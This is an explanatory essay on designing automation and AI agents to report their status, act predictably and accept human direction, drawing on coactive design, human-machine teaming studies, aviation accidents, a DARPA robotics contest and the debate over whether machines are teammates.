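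Programmers worked more efficiently with an assistant that took the initiative than with one that waited for requests, but the more active assistant also disrupted their work. Showing the assistant's presence and the context of its messages reduced the disruption and made its actions easier to follow. This comparison is cleaner than the one between human and artificial pilots because the versions of the assistant used the same underlying technology. However, 18 participants are too few to estimate the benefit precisely, and programmers can ignore an unwanted suggestion more safely than pilots can.

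*Need Help?* (2025), by Valerie Chen and colleagues, also found benefits from a programming assistant that volunteered suggestions. How useful people found the assistant depended on details of its design.

Harang Ju and Sinan Aral ran a much larger experiment for *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), in which more than 2,000 people created advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. Those working with an agent exchanged more messages and produced more per person. Their advertisements had better text but worse images than those of human pairs. The experiment shows the effect of replacing a person with an agent. Like the one with the cognitive model, it can't isolate the effect of anticipating what a partner needs, because the agents also differed from human partners in speed, writing ability and much else.

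Most experiments are also short. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with artificial agents, published between 2007 and 2024. It found that researchers had studied how teams divide and coordinate their work much more than how teams improve over the long term. A single session can miss both improvement and decline. The drone teams took several missions to start sending more updates, and people who receive unnecessary messages may keep reading them for weeks before they stop.

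## Designing machines to report, be predictable and accept direction

A machine sends useful messages only if its designers have worked out what it should report, to whom and when. They also have to decide what people can change in response.

Christoffersen and Woods argue that many automated systems perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that don't communicate or cooperate. They want designers to make machines observable, which requires letting people see what the machine is doing relative to the state of the process it controls. For example, a display showing that an autopilot has turned the control wheel 20 degrees to the left is little help to a pilot unless it also shows that the limit is 23. They also want machines to be directable, which requires letting people redirect them "fluently".

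Engineers can test requirements written in this form. They can put pilots in a simulator, blank the display and ask how much control the autopilot had left. They can also time how long pilots take to change one setting while the automation continues with everything else.

### Ten challenges

In 2004, Klein and colleagues set out ten challenges for building machines that work well with people. The table groups them by what each requires of the machine, gives their original numbers in brackets, and adds examples from the kinds of system covered so far.

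| Demand on the machine | Challenges | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inform others | Signal when it can't do its part (1), show its status and intentions (5), help direct attention (9) | An autopilot warns that it is running out of roll control |
| Take account of others | Model what others are doing and intend (2), interpret their signals (6) | An autopilot treats a long, hard push on the column as disagreement |
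| Be foreseeable | Act predictably, and predict what others will do (3) | A robotaxi responds to flashing lights in the same way every time |
| Accept changes | Accept direction (4), negotiate goals (7), treat plans as open to revision (8) | A coding agent drops one step of its plan when the user objects |
| Limit the extra work | Control the cost of coordinating (10) | An assistant holds a minor message until the pilot finishes a checklist |

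Some of these demands conflict. A machine that adapts to its operator's habits may be more helpful but harder to predict, so the operator may hesitate to adapt in return. A machine's reports keep people informed but also add to their work. Designers often handle this second conflict with an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues warned that such alarms usually sound too early or too late.

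They also described a form of directability that doesn't depend on the machine's cooperation. People set a policy, such as a limit on what the machine may do, and a separate mechanism enforces it. People can change the policy without rewriting the machine's software. Replit's separation of test and live databases works similarly.

### Coactive design, step by step

The ten challenges apply to any machine, so they don't tell an engineer what to build for a particular one. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, offer a method for working that out. They organise most of the challenges under observability, predictability and directability, and apply all three in both directions, so that the machine also has to observe, predict and sometimes direct people. The method has six main steps:

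1. Break the job into tasks and list what each one requires, such as knowledge, sensors, strength or time.
2. List who could perform each task and who could support them.
3. Rate each performer green (can do the task reliably), yellow (can do it, but not always), orange (can do only part of it) or red (can't do it).
4. Rate each supporter green (could make the work more efficient), yellow (could make it more reliable), orange (must help for the task to succeed) or red (can't help).
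5. Choose which kinds of help to provide for, and write down what each party must see, foresee or change for that help to work.
6. Build something that meets those requirements, then check how it affects the other tasks.

Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that Terrence Fong described in 2001. The robot could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive through them, so it rates yellow. A person could improve its judgement, so the person rates yellow too. For that help to work, the person has to see the obstacle, the robot has to ask reliably when it is unsure, and the answer has to affect its route. Fong's robot sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a handheld computer. If nobody answered in time, it decided for itself.

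The colours separate help that a task requires from help that only improves how it is done. Johnson and colleagues call these hard and soft dependencies. A warning to watch your step is soft, because you might have managed without it. In an earlier paper on the method, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues asked 12 people to work in teams of two to eight, collecting coloured blocks from hidden rooms in a computer simulation. Typically, about 60 per cent of what they said was about progress or the location of blocks, and they could have finished the task without sharing this information. The study was small and preliminary, and all the players were human. But it suggests that a designer who provides only for hard dependencies may leave out much of what teammates say to each other.

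The earlier paper also points out that people and machines need matching abilities. A pilot can use an autopilot's status only if the autopilot reports it, and the pilot's guidance helps only if the autopilot's software accepts it.

### An autopilot with a failing engine

The table below applies the method to a four-engined airliner whose autopilot, like the one on China Airlines 006, can roll the aircraft but can't move the rudder. An engine on the right wing is losing power. The ratings are illustrative.

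| Task | Performer | Supporter | What the help requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the wings level | Autopilot: orange, because its roll control has a limit | Pilot: orange, by trimming the rudder | The pilot sees how much roll control is in use, foresees when it will run out, and can trim with the autopilot on |
| Identify the fault | Pilots: yellow, because they may be watching something else | Autopilot: yellow, because a growing correction to one side is evidence of lost thrust | The pilots see which way the autopilot is correcting and when it started |
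| Hold height and speed | Autopilot: orange, because three engines may not provide enough thrust | Pilot: orange, by choosing a lower height | The pilot foresees that the autopilot will hold the height and let the speed fall, and can order a descent without disconnecting it |
| Descend clear of traffic | Pilots: orange, because they can't see all the traffic | Controller: orange | The controller knows that the aircraft has to descend, and how soon |
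| Take over by hand | Pilot: yellow, because the aircraft is out of balance | Autopilot: yellow | The pilot sees how far the wheel must stay turned, and the autopilot holds it there until the pilot has it |

Keeping the wings level produces the most urgent message. Its timing depends on how quickly the autopilot is using up its margin:

projected time to the limit = (limit − present correction) ÷ rate of increase

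Suppose the autopilot's limit is 22.9 degrees of wheel and its correction grows from 7 degrees to 20 in half a minute, or 0.43 degrees per second. It would then go from half its limit to the full limit in about 26 seconds. If the correction grew by only one degree a minute, this would take more than 11 minutes. An alarm fixed at half the limit might therefore leave the crew too little time in the first case and interrupt them unnecessarily in the second.

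A better rule compares the projected time with the time the crew need to notice the problem, understand it and act. If they need a minute, the fast-growing correction needs a spoken warning at 7 degrees, when about 37 seconds remain. For the slow-growing correction, a highlighted gauge is enough at first. The projection can be wrong, because the correction may start to grow faster or more slowly. In turbulence the wheel also moves back and forth, so the system would have to average its position over several seconds.

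The warning should go to both pilots, since one of them may be busy with the engine. It should state the direction of the correction, how much of its limit the autopilot is using, and whether that amount is rising or falling, for example "Autopilot correcting left, half of limit, increasing". The air traffic controller doesn't need this warning, because they can't help level the wings. But if the crew decide to descend, the controller needs to know before the aircraft leaves its altitude. The system could prepare the message about the descent for a pilot to approve and send.

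If a pilot trims the rudder correctly, the autopilot needs less wheel and turns it back towards the centre. The same gauge then shows the crew that the trim is working.

It is less clear whether the warning should also tell the pilots to trim the rudder. In a simulator experiment published in 2001, Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested a similar choice for ice on an aircraft. They divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine. One group had a display that reported the icing condition, another had a display that told them what to do, and the third had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 approaches.

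Both displays helped when their information was accurate, but when it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with the display that gave commands. The groups were small and the task was not an engine failure, but the result favours reporting the autopilot's condition over ordering an action. The autopilot might also be correcting for something other than an engine failure, such as a fuel imbalance or a damaged control surface. If the engine instruments confirm the loss of thrust, the system has a much better basis for recommending rudder trim.

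The method's last step is to check for side effects. Pilots with a reliable warning may stop looking at the wheel, much as the officers of the *Royal Majesty* relied on an alarm instead of checking their position independently. The designer therefore also has to make any failure of the warning system obvious.

### A contest between robot teams

Johnson and colleagues used coactive design in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a 2013 contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Each team's operator controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. The robot had to cross rough ground, connect a hose and open a valve, and drive a car. Teams attempted five versions of each task.

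DARPA restricted the amount of data that teams could send, to encourage robots that worked alone. Johnson's team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, used more data so that the operator could be more closely involved. It won with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up and 23 for the ninth team. Only two of the other eight ranked teams saved more time, and only three saved more data, so keeping the operator involved took relatively little time and data.

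That is a large lead, but the contest didn't control for differences in the teams' skill, software and preparation. Johnson's team, for example, had put a lot of work into a reliable walking algorithm. The winners also developed the method and wrote the account of why they won.

The team first automated grasping and lifting the hose with a script, a recorded sequence of actions. The robot couldn't check its own grip, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it either. After many failures, the team made the script show each action before the robot performed it. This was still inadequate, because if something went wrong, the operator could only abort. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

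In the five hose tasks of the contest, the robot ran 50 scripts. Half needed no intervention. Eight failed even with the operator's help, but the team recovered from all eight. If each script independently had a 16 per cent chance of failing and any failure ended the attempt, the chance of completing ten scripts would be 0.84¹⁰, or about 17 per cent. This estimate is rough because it depends on both assumptions, but it shows how much the ability to recover can matter in a long task, even when each step usually works.

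The operator gave 99 per cent of the commands to the robot's arms by dragging a virtual arm, which turned red if the real one couldn't reach the position. The team had also kept a way for the operator to control each joint directly, and Johnson and colleagues say that three of the five runs would have failed without it. A designer who judged controls by how often people used them might have removed it.

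### The 2025 heuristics

Applying coactive design to every task takes time. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) provides 14 rules of thumb for designers who want a quicker first check. The table summarises them.

| What people and machines must do together | What the design should do |
|---|---|
| Notice events | Make signals easy to tell apart; arrange data so that unusual events look unusual |
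| Make sense of them | Show as much complexity and uncertainty as the situation contains; set data beside its history and expected future |
| Adapt | Interrupt no more forcefully than necessary; let people take full control; let them do more or less of the work as conditions change |
| Shift perspective | Show overview and detail together; make it easy to move between views |
| Coordinate | Explain how the machine generally reaches its outputs; explain the current output; show the mode and what will change it; make the next actions foreseeable; reveal when the machine's picture doesn't match the world |

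The rule on modes requires a display to show what the machine does in the current mode and the conditions under which it will switch, which is more than the cockpit labels in the earlier accidents showed. A display that followed this rule would show a pilot the height at which altitude capture was about to begin, and that selecting a new altitude after that point would have no effect.

The rule about mismatches addresses errors that the machine can't detect. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend displaying the machine's output beside other evidence, so that people can spot the mismatch. On the *Royal Majesty*, this could have meant plotting the radio-based position and the satellite receiver's position on the same map.

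To develop the rules, Jalaeian and colleagues reviewed 120 articles and drew up a list of requirements. They revised the list after eight practitioners used it to evaluate five designs. Another 13 practitioners then used the new version to rate two technologies each, scoring every rule from "clearly violated" to "clearly applied" and explaining their scores. The researchers then revised the rules again.

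This process tested whether designers could understand and apply the rules, but not whether designs that follow them lead to fewer mistakes. Jalaeian and colleagues say the rules still need evaluation in practice.

### The 2026 taxonomy

Besides using the heuristics to judge a design, engineers can use *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) to find requirements they have left out. It sorts 361 requirements from 14 standards, technical reports and research papers into six categories with 21 subcategories. The categories cover sharing information, dividing control, supporting decisions, safety, monitoring performance, and the basic abilities and authority of each party.

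Some of the collected requirements are specific enough to apply to the accidents. Under one, from an international standard for industrial robots, a robot may resume after a detected failure only when someone deliberately restarts it from outside the shared workspace. A comparable rule would have kept the Cruise car in San Francisco still after it hit the woman. Another, from an FAA design standard, is that early warnings of failing automation should allow for the time users need to adjust, which is the principle behind the autopilot warning above.

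Five specialists reviewed the taxonomy and found it coherent and practical. Mavridou and colleagues then tested it on 448 more requirements from 19 other sources, covering fields such as healthcare, defence and manufacturing. They could place 412 of them, or 92 per cent, in an existing subcategory. The other 36 each fitted one of the six main categories.

Few of the requirements in the second collection concern what happens when something goes wrong. One deals with recovering from failure, three with restarting, and four with overriding the robot or shutting it down. None requires a decision aid to report that a problem is beyond its ability. Together these subcategories make up less than 2 per cent of the second collection and about 8 per cent of the first.

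Mavridou and colleagues interpret this as a real gap in current specifications. They may be right, but the number of requirements doesn't measure how well those requirements protect people. One sentence about an emergency stop can cover a whole machine, while a display may need dozens. The counts also depend on the choice of sources. Still, many of the accidents described earlier happened during failures and handovers, so an engineer whose specification doesn't cover these subjects has good reason to re-examine it.

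The checks show that the categories fit existing requirements, but not that engineers who use the taxonomy write better specifications or that the resulting robots work better with people. The researchers leave large industrial case studies to future work.

### Should designers call machines teammates?

Much of this work describes machines as teammates or team players. In *Can Robots Be Teammates?* (2007), Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass questioned whether robots could meet the requirements of successful human teams. They argued that robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self, so people may find them untrustworthy and reject them as teammates.

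Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to the word for another reason. In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), he argues that computers can't be legally or morally responsible, and that treating them as partners can obscure the responsibility of the people who design and operate them. He would rather designers build powerful tools that people control. He thinks these tools, if well designed, can be highly automated and still leave people firmly in charge.

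Defenders reply that the dependence is real whatever people call the machine. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that AI will reach its full potential only if it can work well with people, and that more intelligent systems need more collaborative skill. This is plausible for AI agents, because someone whose agent can delete a database needs to know its plans in a way that someone using a calculator does not.

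Even supporters of the comparison accept much of what Groom and Nass say. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable machine could enter fully into the kind of agreement people make when they work together. They thought future machines might join a team the way a young child or a novice does, taking language literally and anticipating poorly.

The word "teammate" could still do harm if it leads people to expect a colleague's judgement from a machine that doesn't have it. The synthetic-teammate experiments can't answer this question, because they varied whether people believed the pilot was a computer, not whether anyone called it a teammate.

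Most of the requirements hold whether the machine is seen as a colleague or as an instrument. A good colleague would mention that he was struggling to keep the wings level, and a good instrument shows how close it is to its limit, so both views support fitting the same gauge. They also support announcing mode changes, letting people correct one part of the work, holding a correction during a handover, and minimizing unnecessary messages.

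Other requirements survive in a more modest form:

- **Interpreting people's signals:** A machine doesn't have to understand what a pilot is thinking. It can respond to how hard and how long the pilot pushes against it.
- **Negotiating goals:** An autopilot that can't hold both height and speed can show the crew that it has to give up one of them, and let them choose.
- **Keeping an agreement:** A machine can't promise anything, but its makers can ensure that it gives a warning before it stops doing its part.

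Both sides can also accept that people responsible for an automated system need enough time to monitor it and step in. Jalaeian and colleagues treat people as responsible for what a system does even while the automation is in control, but add that without enough time, they will be held responsible for actions they couldn't control. Designers therefore need to identify who is supposed to catch each failure and check that this person would have the information, controls and time to do so. The Uber operator in Tempe was responsible for stopping the car, but the car's only alert came too late for her to stop it.

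Experts disagree about when a machine may overrule a person. Jalaeian and colleagues say that automation must always let users take full control, citing the 737 MAX crashes as a warning. Boeing moved in that direction when it redesigned MCAS so that pilots can overpower it. But some of the specialists who reviewed the taxonomy thought that a robot must sometimes override a person briefly, for example when there is little time. The stall protection on Airbus jets already does this, but the A330's computers stop overriding the pilots when the measured airspeeds disagree. The original MCAS could still override the pilots when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed.
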